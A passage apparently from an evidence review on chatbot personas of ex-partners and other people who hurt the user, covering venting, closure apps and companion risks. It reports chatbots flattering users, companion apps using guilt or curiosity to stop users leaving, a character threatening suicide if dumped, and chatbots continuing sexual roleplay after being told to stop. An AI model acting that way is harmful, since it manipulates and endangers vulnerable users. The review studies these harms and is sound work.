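The persona's replies could increase or reduce her anger. "The chapter was not ready" might provoke her again, while an apology might satisfy her or seem too easily given to count. Neither the punching bag nor the doll replied, so these experiments can't show which is more likely.

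### Venting to a chatbot that listens

The evidence is better for talking to a chatbot about the person than for shouting at a chatbot that plays them. In *AI as your ally*, Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025) had 150 people vent in two ways, one week apart, and varied which came first. According to Singapore Management University, participants recalled a frustrating experience with another person, which they discussed for ten minutes with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, in one session and wrote about in a Word document in the other.

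People felt less angry, frustrated and afraid after talking to the chatbot than after writing alone, but their sadness and stress didn't differ significantly. The chatbot also didn't leave people feeling significantly better supported or less lonely.

Hu and colleagues compared two ways of thinking about an upsetting event and had no group that sat quietly or did something unrelated, so their result need not contradict Bushman's. Writing alone may have kept people going over the hurt, while the chatbot's questions and sympathy interrupted them. In that case the benefit would have come mostly from the replies rather than from letting the anger out.

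In a second experiment, reported in *Emotional support through AI*, Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 279 people to vent to a chatbot or to what they believed was a human. A chatbot generated the replies in both groups, but the researchers lightly edited those in the second group to make them seem human. Stress and loneliness fell and people felt more supported, by similar amounts in both groups. Because everyone vented, some of the improvement could have come from the passage of time or from having someone ask about the problem.

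The two experiments had different results on whether people feel more supported, possibly because the first compared the chatbot with writing, while the improvements in the second were changes during the session. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue more generally that AI support can seem more effective after a minor upset because people expect little emotional understanding from an AI. They studied minor upsets, so their explanation may not apply to people with a history of abuse.

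The main risk with a sympathetic listener is that it agrees too readily. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a set of 2,991 Reddit posts, about half from forums for venting and half from forums for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instruction, once as the writer's close friend and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the replies for comfort, for offering another view of the situation, and for endorsement, which mainly meant agreeing with the writer about what had happened and who was to blame.

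The model endorsed venting posts more than posts asking for advice, by 0.31 standard deviations. The gap shrank to 0.23 when the researchers controlled for the posts' length, topic, level of conflict and negative feeling. Telling the model to act as a friend increased its endorsement and made it less likely to suggest another interpretation. Telling it to act as a therapist had the opposite effects, but both instructions made its replies more comforting.

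Ordinary readers found the friend and the therapist similarly helpful. They noticed only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained raters identified. So a user could easily mistake agreement for good support and become more certain that an ex-partner had acted out of malice. Chi and colleagues analyzed only the text of the model's first reply and did not measure whether anyone became angrier.

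In all of these studies the chatbot was a confidant or an adviser, never the offender. A confidant can sympathize with the user or suggest that the boss had misunderstood, while a persona of the boss has to be the target of the anger. Hu and colleagues' results therefore support telling an assistant about Professor Holt, but they don't show that shouting at the assistant while it plays Holt would help. A user who tries both could ask the assistant to drop the role after the venting, and then to suggest another explanation for Holt's behaviour before it agrees with anything.

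### Does abusing a chatbot change how people treat others?

One Replika user suggested that abusing a chatbot could make people more aggressive in real life, or could give them an outlet that spares someone else. When Taylor wrote about Replika in January 2022, she knew of no studies of how verbally abusing a chatbot affects the user. She turned instead to research on violent video games, but researchers disagree about whether the games make players more violent or less empathetic.

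Bushman's experiment is some evidence for the first possibility. Students who hit the bag while thinking about their critic then gave that critic more noise than the quiet group did. In the fantasy experiment described earlier, people who imagined shouting at a wrongdoer also reported stronger intentions to hurt that person than those who imagined a calm conversation. In both cases, the person at risk was the one they were angry with, which for a user with a persona would be the real ex-partner or boss.

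Venting at a persona could also harm other people. Bushman describes two experiments on displaced aggression, which means taking anger out on someone who didn't cause it. The researchers provoked participants, who then either dwelt on their bad mood or thought about something else. Those who dwelt on it were later more aggressive towards an assistant who fumbled a task. In the second experiment, participants had about eight hours to brood. Someone who spends an evening insulting a persona of their father might, by the same process, snap at a flatmate who drops a plate.

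This evidence makes a spillover plausible, but it is weak. None of the participants had been abusing a chatbot, the effects in Bushman's main experiment were small, and a blast of noise in a laboratory is far less serious than shouting at a partner. The experiments also don't show whether one session still has an effect the next day, or whether a habit builds up over months.

Even if venting at a persona leaves most people slightly angrier, it could still help someone who types an abusive message to the chatbot instead of sending it to the real person. This possibility is harder to rule out than the research on catharsis might suggest, because the people who sat quietly in Bushman's experiment had no way to phone their critic. A fair test would recruit people who were tempted to contact someone in anger, assign some of them to a persona, and record whom they contacted over the next few days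 and what they wrote.

What the user practises probably matters too. A teenager who strikes a cartoon villain with lightning doesn't have to think about anyone real. The man who insulted his chatbot girlfriend and then begged her to forgive him was acting out a pattern common in abusive relationships, and repeating it seems unlikely to help him treat a partner better. With a persona of a real ex-partner, the user could also be rehearsing cruelty towards someone they might still meet.

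Bushman measured aggression within minutes of the punching, so the most obvious time for caution is just after a session. A user who has been shouting at a persona should do something calming or absorbing next, and wait until the next day before sending any message to the real person.

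## Seeking an apology or an explanation, and the risk of rumination

Some users want the person who hurt them to apologise, or at least to explain. In 2025 a start-up released Closure, an app whose personas play people who broke off contact without explanation. Its founder, Anna Iokhimovich, says that a fiancé, a best friend and several recruiters had done this to her. A reporter tried the app for 404 Media's *This Chatbot Promises to Help You Get Over That Ex*. The article is direct evidence of how such personas behave, but weaker evidence of how they affect users, because the reporter made up at least some of the situations.

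### The Closure test

The user chooses a type of person, such as a date, a friend, a relative or a recruiter, and answers a few questions about how they met, the person's age and how things ended. A pop-up warns that the user is about to talk to an AI and that the app won't replace therapy. Then the persona, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time, sends the first message.

| What the reporter described | The apology or explanation | Where the persona took the conversation |
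|---|---|---|
| A recruiter who held many interviews, then hired someone internally | It should have kept the reporter informed. | How the job search was going, and which roles to try next |
| A date who stopped texting | He had panicked because he wasn't ready for anything real. | Asked for another date, he said he would love that but was scared. |
| A friend who stopped replying | The friend had felt overwhelmed, and the reporter had done nothing wrong. | How the two of them could become close again |
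| Roger, a violent ex-partner in prison for assault | He had been thinking about the two of them. | How the reporter was holding up |
| Earl, a violent ex-partner who had threatened murder | He had never meant to hurt the reporter but had felt trapped. | Whether the reporter hated him, then how life had been since |

The model made up all of these explanations except the internal hire, which the reporter had typed in. It also had no basis for the simulated friend's assurance that the reporter had done nothing wrong. Such an assurance might comfort someone who had blamed themselves for no reason, but it might also keep someone from noticing that they had behaved badly, or encourage them to write to a friend who still wants no contact.

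In every chat, the personas apologized and then quickly changed the subject from the hurt to a solution, which for the date and the friend meant getting back together. The reporter hadn't been upset with the imaginary recruiter before the chat but was by the end.

The app opened the chats with Roger and Earl even though the reporter had described serious violence. Roger's persona mentioned a recent visit to the restaurant where the couple had met, but didn't explain how he had got out of prison. Earl's persona first said that he missed the reporter, then began writing as if it were his victim: "I loved you so much, but Earl... he scared me". Someone who has left a violent partner may have received similar messages from him, saying that he misses her, is sorry and wants to know how she is. Getting another from an app could make it harder for her to stay away.

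When the reporter told Roger's persona "I am suicidal", it replied with sympathy, but the app showed no helpline number until the reporter used more explicit words. Iokhimovich called this a bug. The app looked for certain words and phrases, and "suicidal" wasn't on the list until the reporter pointed it out.

Iokhimovich told 404 Media that the personas are apologetic and never confrontational, to avoid causing further distress. This protects users from a persona that sneers at them. But if every user gets an apology, no user can learn anything from it about the person who left, and it can only be valuable as a chance to hear the words.

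For some people that may be enough. One early reviewer on Product Hunt, a site where companies launch new products, used the app to "vent and scream" at a partner of more than four years who had vanished. Another felt surprisingly content after the chatbot version of an ex apologized and "explained himself", and planned to try the app next on parents who had also stopped talking to them. The quotation marks suggest that this reviewer knew the explanation wasn't real. There seems to have been no follow-up on how either reviewer felt a month later.

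### Replicas of ex-partners

The accounts from China are also direct but brief. They come from online comments, collected by Zhang for the South China Morning Post, by users of software that creates a replica of an ex from the couple's saved messages. One user felt much better after finally saying what had gone unsaid. Another realized that their ex had not been as ideal as they remembered. A third uploaded thousands of messages, and the result was simply another break-up. She said it helped her think about the relationship more rationally and gave her the strength to move on.

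These benefits may not depend much on the chatbot's replies. The first user wanted to say something, which people can also do in an unsent letter or to an empty chair. The other two had a replica built from old messages, and rereading a few years of those messages is also likely to turn up forgotten quarrels and cold replies. A fair test would compare people who talk to a replica with people who only reread the messages.

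Some users weren't trying to say goodbye. One man spent a whole night training a replica of his ex-girlfriend and, when she "appeared" on WeChat, exclaimed that the effort had been worth it. Wanqiu, a marriage consultant in Guangdong, warned that a digital ex could foster an attachment that prevents people from forming healthy relationships with real partners. But she didn't regard longing for an ex as cheating, and thought couples could use a digital ex to reflect on past problems.

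### Does a replica keep the user attached?

Wanqiu's warning depends on two claims: that getting over a break-up means no longer relating to the ex as a partner, and that a person who talks to a replica of the ex continues to relate to them that way. If both are true, replicas get in the way of recovery.

The claim about replicas is open to doubt. Voinea, Register and colleagues, who work in philosophy and ethics, argue that people who talk to chatbots are engaging with fictional characters, as they do in novels and video games. A reader can cry over a character in a novel without having a relationship with her. Similarly, the woman whose replica of her ex led to another break-up may have been using it as a story with an ending, to get closure.

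Defending the replica as fiction works only while the user treats it as fiction. Someone who asks it "Why did you leave?" and believes the answer is treating it as a source of facts about a living person. Novels about invented people don't create this problem. The user also can't consistently call the replica a character when a friend worries about them and then accept its explanation as the truth.

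The claim about recovery has more evidence, though all of it is indirect. *Contact With an Ex-Partner Is Associated With Psychological Distress After Marital Separation* recorded samples of daily life from 122 recently separated adults on three occasions over five months. Those who saw their ex more often weren't reliably more distressed at the time, but they were more distressed two months later. This correlation doesn't show that the contact caused the distress. A couple fighting over a house, for example, might meet more often and also be more distressed.

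Looking up an ex online is a closer comparison, because the ex takes no part in it. Marshall's *Facebook Surveillance of Former Romantic Partners*, an early survey of 464 people, found that those who monitored an ex's page felt more distress and longing and reported less personal growth. People who can't let go are the most likely to look, so the survey couldn't show whether the monitoring or the distress came first.

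Marshall later ran four studies to find out. The first followed 194 adults whose relationships had ended within the previous three months, according to PsyPost's *Social media surveillance of ex partners linked to worse breakup recovery*. *Social media observation of ex-partners is associated with greater breakup distress* reports that those who deliberately looked at their ex's Facebook page were more distressed both then and six months later. Other participants kept daily diaries. They felt worse on days when they sought out their ex and still felt worse the next day, which Marshall calls a "next day emotional hangover" in McMaster University's *Unfollow your ex*. Coming across the ex by accident was also linked to a worse mood, but deliberate checking was the most harmful.

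The diary and Facebook results are correlations, but the next-day effect makes it less likely that a bad mood simply caused the checking. Marshall's research also included an experiment, and McMaster University reports that seeing an ex on social media reliably increases emotional pain.

A replica could be better or worse for the user than a profile. A replica made from old messages should cause less jealousy, because it can't reveal a new partner or a holiday as a profile can. But it also replies to the user's questions at any hour, which a profile doesn't do. The user also always opens a replica deliberately.

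Together, these studies support Wanqiu's worry about people who go back to a replica night after night. They don't show that a single conversation does harm, and one that the user plans as a farewell might even help end the attachment.

### How one question leads to another

A user who wants an explanation has a particular reason to keep asking, because each new chat may produce a different one. If the student from the earlier examples asks the Holt persona about the remark in March on three evenings, each time in a new chat, she may come away with three different invented reasons to think about.

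People who search for the meaning of a loss may be the most at risk. *Expressive Writing Can Impede Emotional Recovery Following Marital Separation* reports an experiment in which David Sbarra and colleagues randomly assigned 90 recently separated adults to one of three writing tasks. Two groups wrote about their feelings, either freely or as a story, and the third did a control task. Up to nine months later, participants whom the researchers had judged to be actively searching for meaning in the separation had worse emotional outcomes if they had written about their feelings. The Association for Psychological Science's *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some* reports that Sbarra had set out to compare the two styles of expressive writing and was surprised by the result.

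This is the best evidence on the point, because the writing tasks were assigned at random. It fits the experiment described earlier, in which students who wrote about an unfair professor stayed angrier than those who wrote about neutral subjects. But the search for meaning wasn't assigned at random, and the study was small. Unlike a diary, a persona also replies, and its replies might interrupt the brooding, as a sympathetic listener seems to do, or give the user more to brood about.

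Bourassa, Tackman and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological overinvolvement, emotional distress, and daily affect*, found that people who became too absorbed in their own feelings after a separation had more distress in the following months. The rumination they reported largely accounted for this link. This evidence is also correlational, and the researchers hadn't planned the rumination analysis.

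#### No natural end

Unlike a real ex, who can hang up, a persona is available all night to go over the same subject, and may even try to prolong the chat. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o write the user's side of a short chat, sent a farewell after four exchanges, and collected 200 replies from each of six apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz and 26.5% for Character.AI. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

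The researchers then tested such replies in an experiment with 1,161 adults, who each talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell. Those who got a friendly goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average and hardly ever wrote again. Those who were told "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages on average. Participants' ratings suggest that curiosity kept this second group there, while enjoyment didn't explain the extra time or messages for any of the manipulative replies.

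An extra minute and a half is harmless in itself, and these people had only just met Jessie. But someone who has wondered for a year why a partner left has a much stronger reason to stay for "one more thing". Three of the Closure personas that the reporter tested used a similar line, "Can I explain what happened?", and many of their later messages ended in a question. Iokhimovich says that the app, unlike AI companions, isn't meant to make users "stay and pay". That may well be true of the business, but a model whose messages keep ending in questions can prolong a conversation even if nobody intended it to.

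#### Hearing only one side

A persona may also make the user more certain of their own version of events. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

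In the most relevant of their experiments, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was set to be either sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and trusted it more. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so part of the gap may have come from the non-sycophantic version persuading people that they had been wrong.

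Knowing that the replies come from an AI may not protect the user. In another of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply, which affected them about equally whether they thought a person or an AI had written it. A pop-up like Closure's is therefore probably not enough.

The study's preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), adds a possible reason for these effects. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. A persona of an ex speaks as the ex, so it can't leave the ex out. But when it agrees with the user, the agreement can feel like a confession, and nobody has tested whether this is more persuasive than agreement from an adviser.

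These findings apply best to ordinary quarrels, since the researchers asked for fairly minor conflicts in which the blame was unclear. A woman whose partner beat her is right to become more certain that he was in the wrong, and being less willing to repair the relationship may keep her safe. The apologetic persona is the greater danger for her, because it could make her more willing to go back.

#### Heavy use and well-being

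Heavy users might end up worse off if these habits build up over months. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. The 12% who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than the others. The gap was larger among those who used chatbots intensively or confided in them more.

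These findings are correlational, and the researchers point out that people who are already unhappy may be more likely to seek company from a chatbot. The role of intensity is also uncertain. It appeared when the researchers grouped people by their stated main purpose, but not clearly when they used people's descriptions of their chatbots or the content of their chats. Across all users in the survey, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being, so hours spent with a chatbot may be a poor warning sign unless one also knows what the person uses it for. The survey didn't ask about personas of people who had hurt the user.

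### Questioning the user's conclusions instead

The overit app described earlier questions what the user concluded from the break-up, for example that they weren't good enough, instead of playing the ex. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* reports a randomized trial of the app with 254 adults in the United States and Britain. Half had one conversation with the chatbot and the rest only filled in questionnaires.

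The researchers designed the app to resist sycophancy. They reasoned that a model told both to comfort and to challenge users will mostly comfort them. The app therefore calls the model twice at each turn. In one call, the model writes the reply, using only the instructions for the current stage. In the other, it checks whether the conversation has reached certain milestones, such as identifying a limiting belief, challenging it and seriously considering another interpretation. The conversation can't move on to alternative interpretations until the user has put a limiting belief into words. It ends with a closing message after at most 18 turns.

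The researchers measured distress with a 16-item questionnaire.

| Time after the session | Average fall in distress with overit | Average fall with questionnaires only | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 9.2 points | 3.7 points | 0.70 |
| About 1 month | 9.8 points | 7.3 points | 0.26 |

The effect after a week is large for one short conversation, but a third of the participants didn't answer the seven-day questionnaire. By one month, the comparison group had closed much of the gap, so the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that was happening anyway. The comparison group had nobody to talk to, so the trial can't show whether questioning people's beliefs worked better than sympathy or a persona of the ex would have.

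Participants' comments give some support to the method. One realized that they had been blaming themselves for a relationship in which someone they trusted had failed them. They didn't need to know what their ex was thinking to reach that conclusion, so a persona's invented reasons couldn't have improved it. Some participants found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, while others valued it.

The chatbot's effect in the trial also didn't differ significantly between the 42% of participants who were still in contact with their ex and the rest, which casts some doubt on the idea that recovery requires distance. The break-ups had happened almost 18 months earlier on average, so the results may not apply to someone whose partner left last week.

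They may not apply to abuse either. The app instructs the model to explore other explanations for events the user has interpreted negatively. This is good advice for someone who thinks an unanswered message proves they are worthless. But someone whose partner threatened to kill her has probably already heard many alternative explanations from him, and a chatbot that offers more could make her doubt a correct judgement.

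## When the chatbot hurts the user again

A Character.AI user set up a roleplay in which a partner who had cheated was trying to make amends. The character said it was sorry the user felt that way, "but you just weren't enough for me", and asked how it could have resisted the other woman. The user suddenly realized they were crying. Ma and colleagues found the story on Reddit, where the user added that their self-esteem problems had probably shown.

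This user wanted remorse, but the chatbot rejected them again. Cheating partners in fiction often make excuses or blame the person they betrayed, so the words "cheating partner" may have influenced the reply more than the request to make amends.

Accounts like this one are more relevant here than therapy trials because they describe actual conversations with chatbots. However, most are short posts or survey answers, and users rarely say whether the character represented someone who had hurt them in real life.

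### Why it hurts even when the user knows

Ma and colleagues suggest that the user's attachment to the chatbot made them vulnerable, and that the character had put the user's own insecurities into words. The second point probably matters more, because an insult hurts partly when the listener suspects it is true, and that suspicion doesn't depend on who says it.

Suppose the Holt persona tells the student from the earlier examples that she was never good enough for a doctorate. She knows the model has no information about how good her thesis is, but the remark may still hurt if she has feared this since March and now reads it in what sounds like her adviser's voice. She may also have supplied the wording herself, since a user who builds a persona from real insults gives the model the phrases most likely to hurt.

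*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. Here too, many users felt guilt, grief or distress even though they knew the chatbot was artificial. One felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot.

The researchers attribute this to "perceived reciprocity", the sense that the chatbot is taking part in a relationship. Its replies fit what the user has just written, it seems to share a past with the user, and it has a recognizable personality. A villain in a novel also has a personality but can't answer the reader, whereas a cruel persona can insult the user about their own break-up seconds after they admit to missing their ex.

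This explanation is an interpretation of what people wrote online, and the study didn't test it. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery works about equally well from an AI, which gives the explanation some indirect support, but cruelty might work differently.

### Going back to the trauma

Some users deliberately return to painful scenes through roleplay. This can be a form of trauma re-enactment, which means repeating the situation or feelings of a past trauma. The main source on it is a survey of 344 Character.AI users in Bhat's *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (2025). Throughout January 2025, Bhat kept an anonymous form open on two Reddit forums, the general one for Character.AI and one for people recovering from their use of it. The form asked about helpful experiences as well as uncomfortable or unsafe ones.

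Bhat coded the answers alone and sorted them into seven themes, counting many people under more than one. The theme of hypersexualization and trauma re-enactment includes 104 people, or 30.2%.

That figure covers both re-enactment of trauma and compulsive or increasingly extreme sexual roleplay. Bhat doesn't count the two separately, so it doesn't show how many users re-enact a trauma. One of the three answers quoted under the theme mentions sexual roleplay but no trauma. Recruiting from a recovery forum probably also raised the figure, since such a forum attracts people whose experience went badly. Bhat placed 77% of the respondents under a theme of lost control and addictive behaviour, which would be a very surprising rate among ordinary users.

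No second coder checked the themes, and some of the counts seem inconsistent with the text. Bhat writes that "several users" felt their character was growing alongside them, but the table lists 291. The survey collected no ages or genders, so it can't show who is most at risk. Bhat presents the results as exploratory, and the individual answers are more useful than the percentages.

One respondent wrote that they had become addicted because they had "complete control" over scenarios that recreated feelings related to their trauma. They called it a desperate attempt to cope, and to imitate control over something they had been unable to control.

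This could become a habit. The person couldn't stop the original event, but they can pause, rewrite or end a roleplay, which may be a great relief. But the relief ends with the scene, and nothing in the person's life has changed, so they have a reason to start another one. Bhat similarly suggests that distress and fantasy can reinforce each other.

#### A user who found it helpful

The Reddit user who replays situations that had set off mental health episodes sees the chatbot very differently, as a safe, controlled environment where they can't get hurt or hurt anyone else. In the post that Kieserman and colleagues quote, they credit the practice with better ways of coping and consider it an important part of their recovery.

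Both people valued control, so control alone can't explain why one felt addicted and the other felt better. The difference may be that the survey respondent recreated feelings to get a sense of control within the scene, while the Reddit user replayed situations to find something to do differently outside it. If so, users could watch for warning signs, such as scenes that get longer or more extreme while nothing else changes.

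Professional help might also matter. A user in Ma's data found great comfort in working through trauma and complex PTSD, a condition that can follow prolonged or repeated trauma, with Character.AI while also seeing a therapist. A therapist could help make such roleplay more like planned exposure. But the user in Kieserman's data doesn't mention a therapist in the quoted post, so people may feel that they benefit without therapy.

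The evidence here is a few sentences from each person. None of these people describes the trauma, says how often they repeated it, or says whether the chatbot played the person responsible. Nobody measured their symptoms before and after using the chatbot. Without it, the user who felt better might still have recovered, and the one who felt addicted might have developed another compulsive habit.

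What people write also depends on when they write it. People who still use a chatbot every day have a reason to defend it, and those who have just given it up have a reason to blame it. The two accounts could even describe the same habit at different stages, if an exercise that helped in the first month had become a compulsion by the tenth.

### When roleplay mixes with memory

Fiction can make a painful event easier to approach. One user in Namvarpour's data worked through painful experiences in invented scenarios because the distance made them easier to process. Another found it easier to describe their panic through a scene than to explain it directly. For a teenager who can't yet tell a parent what happened, writing a scene like this could be a first step towards telling someone.

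But the distance doesn't always last. Another user sometimes had trouble telling whether a remembered event had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Others noticed they were starting to behave like the characters they played, one of them to an uncomfortable degree.

The researchers don't say how common such confusion is. Their broader theme of roleplay affecting identity, memory and emotional life covers 664 of 3,930 posts, but it also includes people who enjoyed being cared for by a motherly character. The users' ages are also uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini judged from clues such as mentions of school and parents whether a writer was likely to be between 13 and 17. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those it labelled as relevant to teenagers were relevant, but it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts.

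The risk of confusion seems greater when the persona is based on a real person. Someone who remembers being threatened by a vampire can work out where the memory came from. A roleplayed argument with a persona of the user's mother, set in the family kitchen and full of things she really used to say, has far fewer clues to its source. Months later, the user might remember her admitting something that only the chatbot wrote. Some mourners in Li and Lan's study had similar trouble with chatbots of the dead, but a false memory of an admission could do more damage, for example if the user confronts the mother with it.

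A user who repeatedly plays a frightened child might carry some of the fear into other relationships, while one who practises answering back might become bolder. The posts don't show which is more likely, and none of those quoted is about a persona of an abuser.

### Companions that insult and control

Some people encounter hostility from an AI companion they chose for affection, whereas a user who builds a persona of an abusive ex-partner expects it. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats.

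A 21-year-old woman had a relationship with a Character.AI character that another user had taken from a book. She didn't know the book, and the character seemed like a gentleman at first, but later he told her she looked like an idiot. When she said she was going to a party in a dress, he told her to change because she would attract attention. When she wanted to break up, he wrote, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." She knew he wasn't real, but the threat scared her so much that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

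Another woman's chatbot companion acted jealous of her real boyfriend. While she was visiting his city, it sent phone notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else. She had started calling him her "boy best friend" because the companion reacted a little better to that, the same kind of adjustment people make for controlling partners.

A third participant was roleplaying a lecture with her companion as the professor. She was trying to follow the lesson, but he became obsessed with the male student sitting next to her. A fourth participant's companion blocked her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and she then had to pay for more.

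Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep users. The payment example fits that conclusion, since the company earns money from the argument. But interviews with users can't reveal what the developers intended, and a model could have learned jealousy and threats from romance stories. The study is too small to show how often this happens.

Users also report sexual coercion that they hadn't asked for. In Namvarpour's data, one user set up a character as a parent and the chatbot kept turning the relationship sexual. Another told a chatbot to stop and it replied that it would continue. A Reddit user in Kieserman's data posted a screenshot of a chatbot being sexually coercive and warned readers who, like the poster, found descriptions of sexual assault triggering. For someone whose parent abused them, a comforting parent character that becomes sexual could repeat that betrayal.

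#### Which were built to be hostile

Some characters are labeled as hostile. When Bhat searched Character.AI for "boyfriend", the popular results included "Murderer Boyfriend" and an "aggressive, possessive boyfriend". In other cases, the hostility surprised users.

| Persona | What the maker or user asked for | Was the hostility designed? |
|---|---|---|
| The "aggressive, possessive boyfriend" in Bhat's search | Aggression and possessiveness | Yes |
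| The cheating partner in Ma's data | A partner who had cheated and wanted to make amends | Partly. The user chose the betrayal but not the insult. |
| The companion from a book in Chen and Hiniker's study | A copy of a character with a mental illness | Unclear. The maker may have written it in, or the model may have added it. |
| The jealous professor in the same study | A lecture with a romantic companion | Apparently not |
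| The parent in Namvarpour's data | A parent figure | No |

The cheating partner is the case most relevant to users who make a persona of someone who hurt them. They accept some cruelty for the sake of realism but can't be sure how much the model will add. Users who want an apology are probably the least prepared for the added cruelty.

The surprises are harder to prevent because users can't predict them from a harmless description. If a chatbot ignores a request to stop, some platforms let the user edit its reply, as one user in Namvarpour's study did. Closing the app is safer because the user has to read a reply before editing it.

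### Harmful replies that sound kind

A chatbot can also do harm without being hostile. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested this with simulated users. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, played nine people at high risk, including a man and a woman with PTSD. Each talked to Replika and then to Character.AI in scenarios designed to bring up dangerous subjects. GPT-5 judged whether each reply was harmful in context, for example because it encouraged self-harm or supported a dangerous belief.

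| | Replika | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Replies collected | 1,674 | 1,586 |
| Judged harmful | 15.2% | 35.7% |
| Supportive replies judged harmful after a user announced something risky | 71.8% | 60.3% |

Most of the harm came from Replika agreeing with the user. About 91% of its replies supported or echoed the user, and only 1.4% refused something or set a limit. When a simulated user with PTSD wanted help to keep drinking through the night, Replika promised not to let anyone interfere. In the scenarios about alcohol and drugs, 56.2% of replies were harmful.

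In one scenario, a simulated woman called Emma asked Replika to help her re-enact her trauma. Replika agreed at once, told her "Let's face whatever is haunting you", and asked what she needed it to do first. In this scenario, 28.1% of the replies were harmful, though that is probably only about nine out of 32, judging by the published percentages.

These rates come from conversations designed to go wrong, so they are a poor guide to ordinary chats. The scoring is also less reliable than it appears. GPT-5 agreed with human judgement on 86.8% of 250 exchanges, but if those exchanges were typical, labelling every Replika reply harmless would have been correct about 85% of the time. The general pattern of agreement is more convincing than the exact percentages, especially since it appeared on both platforms.

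None of these chatbots was built to be cruel. On Character.AI, Juneja and Lomidze chose two fairly neutral characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". They avoided openly toxic ones, such as Alice the Bully, the character that some teenagers enjoy tormenting, because these could have inflated the results. They therefore did not measure a rate for hostile personas.

Suppose a woman tells a persona of her violent ex-partner that she must have provoked him. The persona is more likely to tell her she is right because its description calls for a man who blames her and because the model tends to agree with what users say about themselves.

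## Privacy, consent and the rules for platforms

The violent ex-partner in that example may never find out that the persona exists, but he could if the woman publishes it. Her privacy depends on what the company does with her chats. The court papers, laws and company statements on these questions are direct evidence about chatbots of real people, but neither of the two best-documented cases involves someone who made a persona of a person who had hurt them.

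### What the user owes the person imitated

The person a chatbot imitates has an interest in their private messages, their likeness (name, face, voice and manner) and their reputation. The harm they did to the user weakens some of these interests more than others.

Having hurt the user weakens a person's claim to protect their reputation more than it weakens their other claims, but only against true statements. Someone whose partner beat them may tell a friend, a therapist or the police, and telling a chatbot is no worse. But a persona also produces statements that the person never made. If a published chatbot of an ex-partner admits to an affair that never happened, the false admission is unfair to him even if he was violent.

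Private messages are a harder case. The user received them legitimately and may need to keep any threats as evidence. But three years of chat logs with an ex-partner probably also cover his health, his sister's divorce and his friends' secrets. The sister and friends did nothing to the user, and the persona can work without information about them.

Using someone's likeness does the least harm when hardly anyone sees it. In the deepfake therapy described earlier, the offenders presumably never agreed to have their faces animated, but only one patient and two psychologists saw the result. The benefit to the patient can easily outweigh such a small intrusion.

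The harm also shouldn't count for too much, because the user alone decides whether it happened. The student may be right that Professor Holt humiliated her, but someone who can't accept a break-up may feel just as wronged, and some stalkers see themselves as the victim. If people who hurt the user lost their right to privacy, stalkers could claim the same exception.

### Private and published personas

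A persona that only its maker can open is much like an unsent letter. It may affect how the maker later treats the real person, but it reveals nothing to anyone else. A published persona can mislead strangers about a real person and even lead them to that person's home.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Agreed Upon Statement of Facts* (2025), which James Florence admitted, the Massachusetts man made at least three chatbots with the name, image and personal details of a woman he was stalking. He made them on two platforms between about September 2023 and July 2024. If a stranger asked one of them where she lived, it could give her real address and add, "Why don't you come over?"

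GigaLaw's *Man Pleads Guilty to Cyberstalking Using AI Chatbots*, which draws on the Guardian's reading of court documents, describes the woman as a university professor and names CrushOn.ai and JanitorAI among the platforms Florence used. Both let users design a character and direct how it replies, so he needed no more skill than someone who makes a persona of a former boss.

In April 2025 Florence pleaded guilty to seven counts of cyberstalking and one of possessing child pornography. That July a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025). The chatbots were a small part of the case. He had also posted thousands of fake sexual images and used more than 60 accounts to impersonate and harass women he knew, so his sentence is a poor guide to what a court would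 do about a chatbot alone. Nobody can tell how many of the strangers' messages to the professor came from people who had talked to the chatbots.

Another of his victims, a friend of almost 20 years, learned of fake accounts in her name. She became nervous even about going to the grocery store, in case someone there thought they had talked to her online. A public persona could cause the same fear, since it uses a real person's name in conversations that person can't see.

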